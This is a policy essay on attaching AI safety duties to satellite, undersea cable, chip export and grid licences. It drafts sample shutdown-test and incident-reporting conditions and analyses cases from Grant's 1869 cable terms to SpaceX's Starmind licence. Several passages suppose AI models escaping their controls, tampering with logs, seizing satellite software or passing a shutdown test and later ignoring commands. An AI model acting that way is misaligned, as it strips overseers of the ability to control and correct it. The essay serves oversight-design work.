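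Approving a fleet in stages gives an operator a commercial reason to comply, because a good record helps it get the next approval. However, the FCC conceded that SpaceX's upgraded satellites were still untested in orbit, so it was using the record of one design to approve another. This would be a bigger mistake for AI, because an operator can replace the model on its servers in an afternoon, and the old model's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Each stage of an AI licence should therefore depend on things that still apply after the model changes, such as whether the off-switch works and whether reports arrive on time.

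### The Part 100 order

In July 2026 the FCC replaced its satellite rules with a new set called Part 100. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (FCC, 2026) describes the new process as a "licensing assembly line". The FCC presumes that an application serves the public interest if the applicant shows that it complies with the rules. Staff then concentrate on seven kinds of problem, which include waiver requests, foreign ownership and coordination with federal agencies, but not AI safety.

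An applicant that meets every rule therefore has little reason to accept an extra duty. The FCC could add an AI duty to Part 100 for every operator. This would take a round of public comment, but operators could not complain, as Verizon did about its phone-locking duty, that no competitor had to follow it. The FCC could instead ask applicants to accept the duty when they need a waiver.

Part 100 also makes more use of conditional grants. A company can receive its licence before every review is complete, but it cannot deploy or operate whatever is still under review. The order allows this mainly while the company coordinates with federal agencies or other operators, or while the FCC waits for a debris plan. The same arrangement would suit an AI duty that takes time to meet. A company could receive its licence and show it to investors, but would have to pass an outside security audit before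 running customers' software in orbit.

The order also adopts a general framework under which other expert federal agencies could handle part of an application, which could help with the FCC's lack of AI expertise. For example, a federal body that tests AI models could review the security of an orbital data centre's control system. The FCC would get better advice but no additional power, so the question under review would still have to fall within the Communications Act.

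Operators must also share space situational awareness data, according to an FCC (2026) news release. This data shows where satellites are and where they are going, so that other operators can avoid them. The requirement is a good template for a reporting duty because outsiders can catch false reports by checking a satellite's position with radar. Outsiders would have no similar way to notice a missing report about an AI model that tampered with its own logs.

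Most satellite licences now last 20 years, up from 15 under the old rules, unless the applicant chooses a shorter term. This gives the FCC fewer renewals at which to add duties. Outsiders also have less time to suggest duties, because a typical application is open to comment for 15 days. The public had 30 days to comment on SpaceX's application for orbital data centres, from 4 February to 6 March 2026, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

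Part 100 keeps deployment milestones but requires a surety bond only from operators that join a processing round, in which companies apply together for the same frequencies and gain a defined status for sharing them. SpaceX posted no bond for Starmind.

### What the Starmind licence requires

The Starmind licence of 25 November 2026 gives SpaceX much more time to deploy its satellites than the earlier rules would have. Before Part 100, the general rule required operators to deploy half of a fleet within six years and the rest within nine.

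| Years after the grant | Earlier general rule | Starmind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half of the fleet | No target |
| 7 | No target | One satellite |
| 9 | The whole fleet | 100,000 satellites |
| 12 | No target | 500,000 satellites |
| 14 | No target | The whole fleet, up to 1,000,000 |

A satellite counts only if it works in its assigned orbit, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). One working satellite would therefore be enough to meet every deadline until November 2035. The licence lasts 15 years, and CircleID reports that the term starts only when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If SpaceX waited until the 2033 deadline, the licence would run until 2048, and so would any AI duty in it without an end date.

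SpaceX originally asked for orbits as high as 2,000 km. The licence allows six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km, but the accepted debris plan covers only the two below 600 km. Air resistance brings a dead satellite down from 500 km within years, but one at 1,000 km can stay up for centuries. SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and get its licence changed before it uses the other four bands, which start at 686 km.

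SpaceX also asked to leave some dead satellites in high Earth orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun, instead of bringing them down within five years. The FCC deferred that request.

*SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026) points out that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of the satellites above 600 km. Unless SpaceX moves many of them lower, it will need the FCC's approval again well before its 2035 deadline for having 100,000 satellites in orbit. The licence for a million satellites is therefore less final than it appears.

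The radio conditions allow SpaceX to use 18.8–19.3 GHz from satellite to ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz from ground to satellite only as a backup for tracking satellites, checking their condition and sending commands. SpaceX must coordinate with other operators, accept interference from them, and immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

SpaceX's twice-yearly reports to the FCC must also state how often it acted to avoid a close approach. None of the conditions that CircleID and GeekRadar describe concerns the computing on board, so none would require SpaceX to report that a customer's AI model had broken into a satellite's control software.

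### What the objectors wanted

Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) petitioned against the licence. Concerns in the proceeding included interference, crowded orbits and debris. The FCC rejected the petitions, but it dealt with much of the interference problem by restricting SpaceX to backup radio without protection from interference. It declined to judge whether orbital data centres made commercial sense, according to Canales.

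The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on the safe and sustainable use of space, filed comments instead of a petition. Besides radio interference, it wanted the FCC to consider the effects of frequent launches, of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and of the whole fleet on astronomy.

The AAS argued that Starmind would damage the work of federally funded observatories. When SpaceX replied that it planned to deploy the satellites in phases, the AAS took this as an implicit admission that the threat was real. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Marcia Smith, 2026) quotes a statement in which the AAS also argued that the FCC had to protect astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency" that could.

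The FCC rejected this argument, which could also support an AI duty. It ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. It had taken a similar position in July, when, after more than 1,800 people and organisations had commented, it approved Earendil-1, a test satellite with a large mirror meant to reflect sunlight onto the ground at night. *U.S. approval of giant 'space mirror' satellite alarms astronomers* (Randolph, 2026) reports that the ruling left no one responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites.

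The FCC had been more willing to help astronomers in 2022. Its first Gen2 licence required SpaceX to work with the National Science Foundation, which funds many American observatories, on reducing the satellites' effect on telescopes. They signed an agreement in January 2023. The FCC made the two decisions under the same statute but different leadership. A duty that depends on a broad reading of the FCC's powers can therefore disappear from the next licence without a court ruling or a new law.

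Environmental groups objected to the lack of an environmental review (Common Dreams, 2026, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*). Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental impact (Grossman, 2026, *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*). SpaceX had argued in March that federal environmental law did not apply (SpaceX, 2026, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*). On 30 September, eight weeks before the Starmind decision, the FCC exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*).

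*Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the licence. Because the FCC's Space Bureau issued it, they must ask the commissioners to review it before they can go to court. Earlier cases against Starlink are not encouraging. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to consider Viasat's environmental case against a Starlink licence, partly because environmental law does not protect a company from losing business to a competitor. In 2024 it rejected a challenge to the first Gen2 licence from the International Dark-Sky Association, which campaigns against light pollution.

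If the FCC adopted an AI duty and then failed to enforce it, critics would face similar obstacles. A competitor would have the money to sue but might not have suffered the right kind of harm. A safety group would struggle to show that one missing incident report had harmed its members. The condition could require the FCC to publish each report, or a notice that the operator had missed the deadline, so that Congress and journalists could follow up.

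### Why lasers weaken the licence

SpaceX plans to send almost all of Starmind's data by laser between the orbiting computers and Starlink satellites. Operators will use radio only if the laser links fail.

The Communications Act requires a licence to transmit "by radio", and the FCC's rules define radio waves as those below 3,000 GHz. Satellite lasers typically use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.55 micrometres, which corresponds to a frequency of roughly 193,000 GHz, about 65 times the limit. SpaceX therefore needs no FCC licence for the lasers themselves.

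If the FCC withdrew Starmind's radio licence because SpaceX had ignored a reporting duty, the satellites would lose their backup control link. Their main link, which uses lasers, would still work, and customers might not notice. Relying on lasers alone would be risky for SpaceX, because a laser has to point precisely at its target and a satellite that starts to tumble can lose contact. But the FCC would probably not carry out the threat, since it would also be taking a risk by making a million satellites harder to control.

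The data still has to reach the ground, and Starlink's satellites send it there by radio. Starlink's licence therefore gives the FCC more leverage over Starmind than Starmind's own licence does. An effective condition would forbid Starlink from carrying data for an orbital data centre that had broken its safety duties. This would cut customers off from the data centre but leave its backup radio working, so SpaceX could still steer the satellites and bring them down.

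Such a condition has two weaknesses. Starlink already has its main licences, so the FCC would have to wait until SpaceX asked for something new, such as the rest of the Gen2 fleet. The condition would also work only while Starlink used radio to reach the ground, and companies can send data to ground stations by laser instead. Clouds block the beam, so an operator needs stations in several places with different weather, but a company running data centres worth billions of dollars could afford them.

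A satellite with no radio would need no FCC licence, and the debris rules would not apply to it. It would still need a launch, which the FAA can block if the payload would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy. The FAA does not review aspects of a payload that the FCC regulates, so it would review more of a satellite that had no FCC licence. But that review happens before launch, and the FAA does not supervise the satellite for the next 15 years.

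Few operators are likely to give up radio entirely. A backup link costs little compared with losing a satellite full of AI chips, and insurers and customers may insist on one. As long as operators want that link, the FCC can attach duties to it, but the duties should concern control of the satellite, since that is the link's purpose.

### AI duties that could still attach

The FCC could most easily defend a duty to secure the command link. Anyone who can send commands to a satellite can make it transmit on other operators' frequencies or steer it into another satellite. The licence could require SpaceX to encrypt its commands, check who sent them, and keep the computers that run customers' software separate from those that control the engines and transmitters. An outside auditor could inspect the design before launch and test the ground stations every year.

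The FCC would have evidence for such a duty. In February 2022 Russian attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network by breaking into the system that managed them. If a model running on a satellite escaped as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, it might first reach the system that controls the satellite.

Requiring operators to prove they can switch satellites off also has a precedent. The FCC's old satellite rules required every satellite to have a way to end its radio transmissions permanently, such as a ground command or a timer. The debris rules require operators to remove stored energy at the end of a satellite's life. An AI duty would extend these requirements to onboard computers, which could otherwise keep running and communicate by laser after the radio had stopped.

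A condition might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

> (a) Before deploying any satellite above 600 km, the Licensee shall show, on a satellite in orbit, that its ground controllers can stop all customer computing with a command sent only over the backup radio link.
>
> (b) Every six months the Licensee shall repeat this test on 300 satellites that the Authority selects at random, and shall report how many failed to stop customer computing within ten minutes.
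>
> (c) If more than three satellites fail, the Licensee shall deploy no more satellites until the Authority accepts a written plan to correct the fault.
>
> (d) The Licensee shall notify the Authority within 24 hours if, without the controllers' permission, software on a satellite changes the satellite's orbit, transmits by radio or rejects a command.
>
> (e) If the licence ends or the Authority revokes it, the Licensee shall stop all customer computing within 24 hours and shall keep the backup link working until it has disposed of every satellite.

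A sample of 300 is enough to find a serious fault even in a fleet of a million. If 3% of the satellites could not be switched off, the test would halt deployment about 98% of the time. If only 1% had the fault, it would do so about a third of the time. In a fleet of a million, that 1% would be 10,000 satellites that could not be switched off. The FCC could set a stricter limit, but radiation and ordinary wear will always disable some equipment, so a limit of zero would stop deployment for reasons unrelated to AI.

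The test shows only that the satellites obey commands on the day of the test. A model that had taken over a satellite's software might pass and then ignore a later command. A hardware timer that cut power to the computers unless the ground renewed its permission every few days would be harder to defeat, for the same reason as an expiring chip licence. However, a long fault on the ground could then shut down computing that hospitals or emergency services relied on.

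The clause leaves out model restrictions and safety tests, which would be even harder to defend now that the FCC has ruled that astronomy is outside its jurisdiction. Reports of software firing a satellite's engines without permission are much closer to the FCC's existing work.

SpaceX's request to use the higher orbits would be a good opportunity to propose the clause. The company will need the FCC's consent for most of its planned fleet, and it wants an exception to the five-year disposal rule. Its final debris plan ought to explain how it would dispose of satellites that no longer obey commands, whatever the cause. A safety group could ask the FCC to make these tests part of that plan, and SpaceX might accept them because they would be a small burden compared with a long delay.

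The FCC should base the clause on radio interference as well as debris. If a court held that the FCC has no power over debris, a shutdown test that appeared only in the debris plan would probably be invalid too. A satellite that ignores commands may also transmit on frequencies that other operators are using, and preventing such interference has been a federal regulator's job since 1927.

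## Conditions for crossing a border: cable landings, foreign satellites and chip exports

In 1869, President Ulysses S. Grant set terms for landing a French telegraph cable in Massachusetts without any statute to support him. Later presidents also claimed this power, until Western Union contested it in court in 1920 and 1921. By contrast, the FCC could cite a radio statute when it began to write debris duties into satellite licences.

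### Telegraph cables before the law

In 1868 France gave the French Atlantic Cable Company a 20-year monopoly on telegraph traffic between France and the United States. The company planned to land its cable with permission from Massachusetts but not from Congress. To avoid a federal decision, it would have a new company, chartered by Massachusetts, lay the last stretch from the beach to international waters and splice it to the French cable there. Technically, no foreign cable would then enter the country (Swett, 2022, *The Reconstruction of Federalism*).

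The Senate passed a bill on foreign cables, but it reached the House the day before the session ended. In July 1869, with Congress in recess and the cable ship on its way, Grant let the cable land on three conditions. The company had to give up its monopoly, follow the terms of the Senate's bill, such as priority for government messages, and obey any regulations Congress adopted later. The last condition was a conformity clause, which makes a permission subject to future rules.

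The company still had its monopoly when Congress returned in December. France revoked the monopoly in March 1870, and the company received formal federal approval that June, almost a year after its cable landed. By 1871 it had joined a cartel of cable companies that set prices together, which Grant's conditions had not forbidden. In 1875 Grant announced new terms for future cables, including a ban on mergers with other cable companies. Congress wrote some similar terms into acts for individual companies, but it passed no general law on foreign cables until 1921, so the conformity clause had no general rules to bring into force.

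Grant would have had more leverage if he had insisted that the monopoly end before the cable came ashore. The government faced the same problem in 1896, when it sued to stop a cable between Coney Island and Haiti. According to the case report on OpenJurist, the court refused a preliminary injunction because the company had already completed the connection and the government had not shown that a delay would cause irreparable harm.

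### The Miami cable

In 1920 Western Union, an American company, tried to land a cable at Miami Beach. The cable ran to Barbados, where it would connect to a British company's cable from Brazil. Brazil had given the British company a monopoly that kept American companies from running cables directly between Brazil and the United States. President Woodrow Wilson sent naval vessels to stop the landing, and Western Union left the end of the cable on a buoy just over three miles from the beach.

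Western Union then proposed to splice the new cable into one of its existing cables between Florida and Cuba, much as the French company had planned to use a splice in 1869. Western Union also went to court over a separate cable between Miami and Miami Beach. According to a news report in Utah Digital Newspapers, it asked for an order to stop naval officers from threatening to destroy that cable.

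The government sued to block both the landing at Miami Beach and the route through Cuba. Hand (1921), the federal judge in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, refused to block either in February 1921. He wrote that Congress could regulate cables, but that its failure to do so did not give the President that power. Hand asked why a President who could stop a cable without a law could not also stop imports of silk or steel on the ground that they might reduce wages.

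On appeal, the Second Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921). Sometimes Congress had given permission for cables, sometimes the President had, and some companies had landed cables without any permit. The court found no established practice that could support the President's claim. Presidential conditions had influenced what companies did for half a century without becoming legally enforceable.

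Congress passed the Cable Landing License Act on 27 May 1921, three months after Hand's ruling, which the Supreme Court later reversed with the consent of both parties. The Act requires a written licence to land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country. According to the FCC's copy of the statute, *Title 47*, the President may refuse or revoke a licence, after notice and a hearing, to promote national security or to help American companies secure landing rights abroad. The second ground put Grant's demand for equal treatment into law.

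The Act's express power to set terms is narrower. It covers terms needed for "just and reasonable rates and service", according to the official text on GovInfo. A security condition seems to rest mainly on the power to refuse or revoke a licence for security reasons. Anyone proposing an AI duty should therefore explain how it protects national security and why the government could have refused a licence that lacked it.

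### How a mitigation agreement works

The FCC now issues cable licences on the President's behalf, after consulting the State Department and other agencies. For applicants with significant foreign ownership, it also relies on Team Telecom, a committee of the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments. The committee worked informally for years until an executive order in April 2020 gave it a legal structure and deadlines. Its reviews, which normally have five steps, also cover foreign-owned companies that want to carry international telephone and data traffic.

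1. The company applies to the FCC and discloses its owners, its route and its landing points.
2. The FCC refers the application to Team Telecom, which sends the company questions about its equipment, staff and customers.
3. The committee has 120 days for a first review and can take another 90 if it finds a risk that ordinary terms would not resolve. The first period starts only when the committee decides that the company's answers are complete.
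4. It advises the FCC to grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it if the company signs a mitigation agreement, a security contract with the government.
5. The FCC makes compliance with the agreement a condition of the licence, so a company that breaches the contract also breaches its licence.

The FCC therefore does not need to judge whether a cable is vulnerable to spies, and an expert agency could negotiate AI safety terms on the FCC's behalf in the same way.

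Many of the usual terms would need little change.

| Typical term for a cable or telecom company | Version for an AI data centre |
|---|---|
| Log who enters the landing station or uses the control system | Log who enters the server rooms or administers the machines |
| Vet staff who have access to important equipment | Vet staff who could copy model weights |
| Run the control centre from an approved location | Keep the shutdown controls in an approved location |
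| Ask before changing major suppliers | Ask before changing suppliers of chips or management software |
| Report break-ins and allow audits | Report AI incidents and allow audits |

The terms of a cable agreement can be specific. Google and Meta planned to use a Pacific cable from the United States to Hong Kong. In 2020 Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong link because China might obtain Americans' data through it. The companies dropped that link, and in December 2021 Team Telecom supported licences for the parts to Taiwan and the Philippines. Google and Meta agreed to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours.

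Some cable licence holders, such as Google and Meta, also develop frontier AI, so a cable licence can bind a developer directly, whereas a data centre licence often binds only the developer's landlord. Any AI safety duty in a cable licence would still have to concern the cable, for example by requiring a report if an AI model broke into its control system.

### China Telecom Americas

China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, signed a letter of assurances in 2007 as a condition of its permission to carry international traffic. Its promises included protecting records of its American customers from unauthorised access and notifying the government of certain changes. A Senate investigation in 2020 found that Team Telecom had made very few visits to check on Chinese carriers in more than a decade.

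In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies asked the FCC to revoke the company's permission. The FCC did so in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the affected services. It found that China could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications, and that the company had broken its 2007 promises. The FCC also refused to try a stricter agreement, because that would have depended on the company to report its own problems honestly, and the FCC no longer trusted it to do so.

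China Telecom Americas appealed, partly because the FCC had decided the case on written evidence without a live hearing. In December 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocation and found the written procedure fair. The condition was enforceable in law, but the company lost its permission only 14 years after making its promises. During that time the government had few penalties stronger than a complaint but weaker than a complete ban.

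The revocation also didn't stop the company from offering data centre and cloud services, which did not need the permission it had lost. In 2024 the Commerce Department was investigating those services. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, counted five companies that lost or failed to obtain international authority between 2019 and 2023. He complained in April that many of them "continue to operate or potentially operate". If a regulator attaches an AI duty to a telecom permission, an operator that loses the permission might likewise lose its telephone business but keep its AI servers.

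### The new cable rules

The FCC began a major revision of its cable rules in August 2025. Its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) aims to keep out foreign adversaries, encourage investment from allies and simplify approvals. A second order followed in June 2026. According to Converge Digest (2026), qualifying applicants are now presumptively exempt from Team Telecom's review if they certify that they meet stricter security standards and accept continuing oversight.

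A review can delay an expensive cable by months, so companies have a commercial reason to accept conditions that let them avoid one. The FCC could offer applicants with an AI business a similar choice between accepting a fixed list of duties, such as a yearly shutdown test, and waiting for a full review. A fixed list is also fairer than private negotiation because every applicant can see the terms. However, it relies on applicants to certify honestly, and officials lose the chance to ask about risks the list leaves out.

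The June order also extended licensing to the owners and operators of submarine line terminal equipment, which connects an undersea cable to networks on land. This equipment may belong to someone other than the cable's owner. Akin Gump's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* explains that whoever controls the equipment can disrupt the cable or manipulate the data it carries. The FCC gave these companies a blanket licence, which applies to a whole class of operators, with conditions attached.

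The industry group INCOMPAS (2026) asked the FCC not to make cable owners police the companies that run the terminal equipment. A data centre owner could make the same objection to a duty to supervise its customers. The blanket licence is one answer, because it lets the authority act directly against the company that controls the equipment. A similar licence for large cloud customers would let an authority penalise an AI developer that hid an incident from the data centre owner, but creating one would probably require a new statute.

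Fines for routine breaches of cable licences can be very small. Four companies that failed to renew their landing licences on time agreed to share a $45,000 fine, according to Law360's *FCC Fines Undersea Cable Cos. For Expired Landing Licenses*.

### Terms for foreign satellites

A government with no satellites of its own can set terms for a foreign operator that wants to sell internet service in its country. The satellite's signal reaches the country whether or not the government agrees, but customers need terminals that transmit back to the satellite, and the operator may also want a ground station there. The government can require a licence for the terminals, stop them at customs and prevent local banks from collecting subscriptions.

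In May 2025, India's telecom ministry issued additional security rules for satellite internet companies. The rules require companies to support lawful interception, report where terminals are and be able to cut off service in particular areas. SpaceX's Starlink wanted to enter India's large market and accepted the terms before it had any paying customers there. It received its operating licence in June.

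In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the social network X. Elon Musk controls both X and Starlink, and the judge had frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover fines against X. Starlink told the telecom regulator, Anatel, that it would not block X until it regained access to its money. Anatel officials warned that Starlink could lose its licence to operate in Brazil, where it had about 250,000 customers. Within days Starlink complied, while continuing to dispute the freeze.

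Iran had much less leverage because it had never licensed Starlink. Iranians smuggled in terminals, and SpaceX kept providing service. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The agency's Radio Regulations Board agreed that the service was unauthorised, but the agency has no power to switch off a satellite. Iran could jam signals and punish users, but SpaceX had no licence, bank account or ground station in Iran for the government to take away.

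Orbital data centres would weaken landing rights further. A customer in Brazil could rent a computer in orbit without a dish, connecting over the internet while the satellite sends its data to a ground station in another country. Refusing a landing right would therefore not keep the service out, though Brazil could still forbid local companies to buy it or set terms in its own purchases. A country that hosts one of the main ground stations would have much more leverage.

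### Reciprocity

Foreign satellite operators also need the FCC's permission to serve American customers. The FCC's *Space Bureau and Office of International Affairs Seek Comment* (2026) traces the present system to 1997. The FCC presumes that satellites from World Trade Organization (WTO) countries should be allowed to offer most services in the American market. Applicants outside that presumption must show that their home countries give American satellites a fair chance to compete. The FCC can attach conditions to protect competition and generally holds foreign satellites to the same technical rules as American ones.

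About a quarter of the more than 200 satellite systems on the FCC's approved list have foreign licences. The FCC now questions whether other countries treat American operators as well as the US treats theirs. It notes that Brazil charges foreign satellites higher annual fees and that Gulf states usually give telecom licences only to locally registered companies. The draft EU Space Act would add requirements for companies from outside the EU.

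In December 2026 the FCC is due to vote on whether to seek comment on restricting foreign companies as their home countries restrict American ones. Neenan (2026), in *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing*, quotes Carr's plan to apply "the same types of restrictions". Canadian operators would be among those affected. SpaceQ (2026) notes that the Canadian company Telesat faces the reciprocity review for its satellites, while its American subsidiary benefits from the FCC's faster licensing rules for ground equipment.

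Suppose Brazil required Starlink to report AI incidents on satellites that serve Brazilian customers. Under a reciprocity rule, the FCC might require the same reports from satellites licensed in Brazil, one of the foreign countries with the most systems on the approved list. That would spread the duty to a second country, although the FCC would intend it as retaliation and still need a basis in the Communications Act. The FCC could not retaliate this way against a country with no satellites.

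The United States has other ways to retaliate. In October the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, threatened European companies with "devastating" retaliation if the EU restricted American competitors' access to parts of its market, according to Meduza's *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation* (2026). American officials have since challenged the Space Act's reach over foreign companies, Faleti reports in *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach* (2026).

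The draft Act could reduce such disputes by letting the European Commission waive some requirements for operators from countries whose rules it judges equivalent. An operator could likewise meet an AI duty with an incident report it had already filed at home. At present this would help few American satellite operators, since few have such a duty at home.

### Chip exports

Export licences for AI chips are more directly related to AI safety than cable or satellite permissions are, because the chips are made mainly to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department grants these licences under a 2018 statute that covers national security and foreign policy. The department can refuse an export or attach conditions, which may bind the seller, the buyer and the company that operates the chips.

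A 2024 rule let foreign data centres apply for "validated end user" status, which lets them receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and network security, explain how they screened customers, and agree to reporting requirements and on-site reviews. The rule therefore applied many of the duties that suit a data centre licence to facilities outside the United States.

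The Gulf deals used the same kind of leverage. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The department required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions but gave few details when it announced them. The companies report to the government, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they comply.

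A government can also use an export licence to raise money. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 chip in China. The payment did not control how buyers used the chips. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying them, so the American government got little money or leverage.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule to review exports of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. A seller could ship to China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers. The buyer needed procedures to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the chips could not go to military users. The American government can check the tests and the quantities before the chips leave, but it depends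 on the buyer for most of the other conditions.

Existing conditions on chip exports mostly concern who receives the chips and who may use them. None described here requires a data centre to report that an AI model has escaped its controls. Such a duty would fit the purpose of export law if the model could attack American networks or help a foreign military. The host government might object to a company on its territory reporting incidents to the US government, so the agreement could require the company to send each report to both governments.

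Smuggling cases show the limits of written commitments. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether a new condition has reduced smuggling.

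The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Nvidia had developed location software by December 2025, but customers could choose whether to install it. A location check could not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, so the operator would still need to screen its customers.

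### What the authority can take back

Cables, satellites and chips differ most once the equipment is working.

| Equipment | What the authority can still withdraw | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea cable | Permission to operate the cable in the country | The cable outside the country and its other landing points |
| Foreign satellite | Local customers, terminals and ground stations | The satellite and its customers elsewhere |
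| Exported AI chips | Later shipments, repairs and software support | Working chips already delivered |

Of the three, the authority has the most power over cables, because one end lies on its territory. The U.S. Code's *Preventing landing or operating of cables; injunction* allows a federal court to order that an unlicensed cable stop operating or be removed. Stopping or removing a busy cable would also cut off the people who depend on it. An exporter's government cannot recover chips from a foreign building without the host country's help. Chips that stop working when a licence expires would change this, but current export conditions cannot depend on them.

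The exporting country can keep some leverage by sending chips in batches. Suppose a company is to receive 100,000 chips in five batches of 20,000. It could gain $10,000 per chip, or $200 million in total, by diverting a batch to a forbidden customer. Each chip it receives later and uses lawfully would earn it $8,000. If there is a 50% chance that inspectors discover the diversion and stop later deliveries, the company compares the $200 million with an expected loss of $4,000 for each chip not yet delivered.

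| Batch diverted | Chips still to come | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80,000 | $320 million |
| Second | 60,000 | $240 million |
| Third | 40,000 | $160 million |
| Fourth | 20,000 | $80 million |
| Fifth | 0 | $0 |

The threat deters diversion of the first two batches but not the last three. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would also protect the third batch, since the expected loss would rise to $288 million. No inspection rate protects the last batch unless the company fears another penalty or wants to buy the next generation of chips. An authority should therefore make the last batch small and link it to future licences.

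A condition for a foreign data centre might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

> (a) The Exporter shall deliver the chips in batches of no more than 10,000. The last batch shall contain no more than 2,000.
>
> (b) Before each batch after the first, an inspector approved by the Authority shall count the chips already delivered and check their serial numbers.
>
> (c) The Operator shall identify every customer that uses more than 1,000 chips, including customers that connect from abroad, and shall keep access logs for two years.
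>
> (d) The Operator shall notify the Authority and the host government within 24 hours of learning that an AI model at the Facility has gained access to an outside computer system without permission, or has continued to run after an order to stop.
>
> (e) The Exporter shall deliver no further chips while more than ten chips are unaccounted for or the Operator has failed to send a notice required by paragraph (d).

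Paragraph (e) gives the authority a penalty it can use without cutting off existing customers, which makes the threat more credible than the complete ban China Telecom Americas faced. The condition binds the exporter as well as the operator because the exporter is usually within reach of the licensing country's courts. The ten-chip allowance leaves room for lost or broken equipment.

Counting chips is much easier than discovering an incident that the operator has hidden. The authority could ask the inspector to compare the access logs with a sample of customer complaints at each visit, but the visits end once the last batch of chips arrives. A separate duty to allow inspections for as long as the chips remain in use would let the visits continue, provided the host government agreed to let the inspectors in.

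## Connection agreements for telephone networks and electricity grids

A large data centre usually needs its interconnection agreement, which Australians call a connection agreement, for as long as it operates, so the network owner keeps its leverage after the chips arrive. Thomsons, an Australian law firm, describes the connection process as the biggest legal and commercial constraint on most large data centre projects, with queues of several years in some regions. *Power, planning & data centres* (Miechel and Camenzuli, 2026) reports that in July 2026 data centres wanted about 28 gigawatts of capacity in New South Wales, where average daily demand is 7.5 to 10 gigawatts. An applicant that rejects the network owner's terms can lose its place in the queue to one that accepts them.

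The network owner also has its own reason to care how customers behave, because a fault at one connection can interrupt service for everyone else. Demanding safe behaviour is therefore part of an electricity company's ordinary job. But a network owner can also use safety as an excuse to keep rivals out, as happened with telephones.

### Marconi, AT&T and the Carterfone

In the early 1900s the Marconi company usually leased radio sets to ships together with an operator. It told its operators not to exchange messages with stations that used rival equipment, except in emergencies. A ship with a German set might therefore be unable to send a telegram through a nearby Marconi station on the coast.

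Germany called a conference on the problem in 1903, and in 1906 governments meeting in Berlin signed the first International Radiotelegraph Convention. It required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whichever radio system the other used. Governments could exempt some stations, and several refused to sign a separate agreement on messages between ships. A new convention in 1912 extended the requirement to messages between ships. The rule is still in the convention of the International Telecommunication Union. It lasted because anyone could check it, since a station either accepted a message or did not, and because it applied to every company in the countries that signed.

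The American telephone company AT&T bought up competitors and refused to connect many of the others to its long-distance lines. In December 1913, with the Justice Department threatening an antitrust case, AT&T's vice-president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the Attorney General promising that the company would sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competitors, and connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance network. The independents had to pay an extra charge for each call, and the promise did not cover local calls between their customers and AT&T's.

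The Kingsbury Commitment predated the FCC by two decades. Its limit on purchases lasted less than eight years, since many independents wanted to sell and in 1921 Congress let AT&T buy them with a regulator's approval. The duty to connect lasted longer. The Communications Act of 1934 allowed the FCC to order companies to connect their networks, and a 1996 law made connection a general duty. AT&T could accept this part of its promise because it earned money from the extra long-distance calls.

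AT&T also banned customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, sold the Carterfone, which let people in the field talk to telephone users by radio. The user placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to the telephone line. AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used it. In 1968 the FCC ruled that the ban was unlawful because the Carterfone did not harm the network, but it allowed telephone companies to propose reasonable protections against devices that might harm it.

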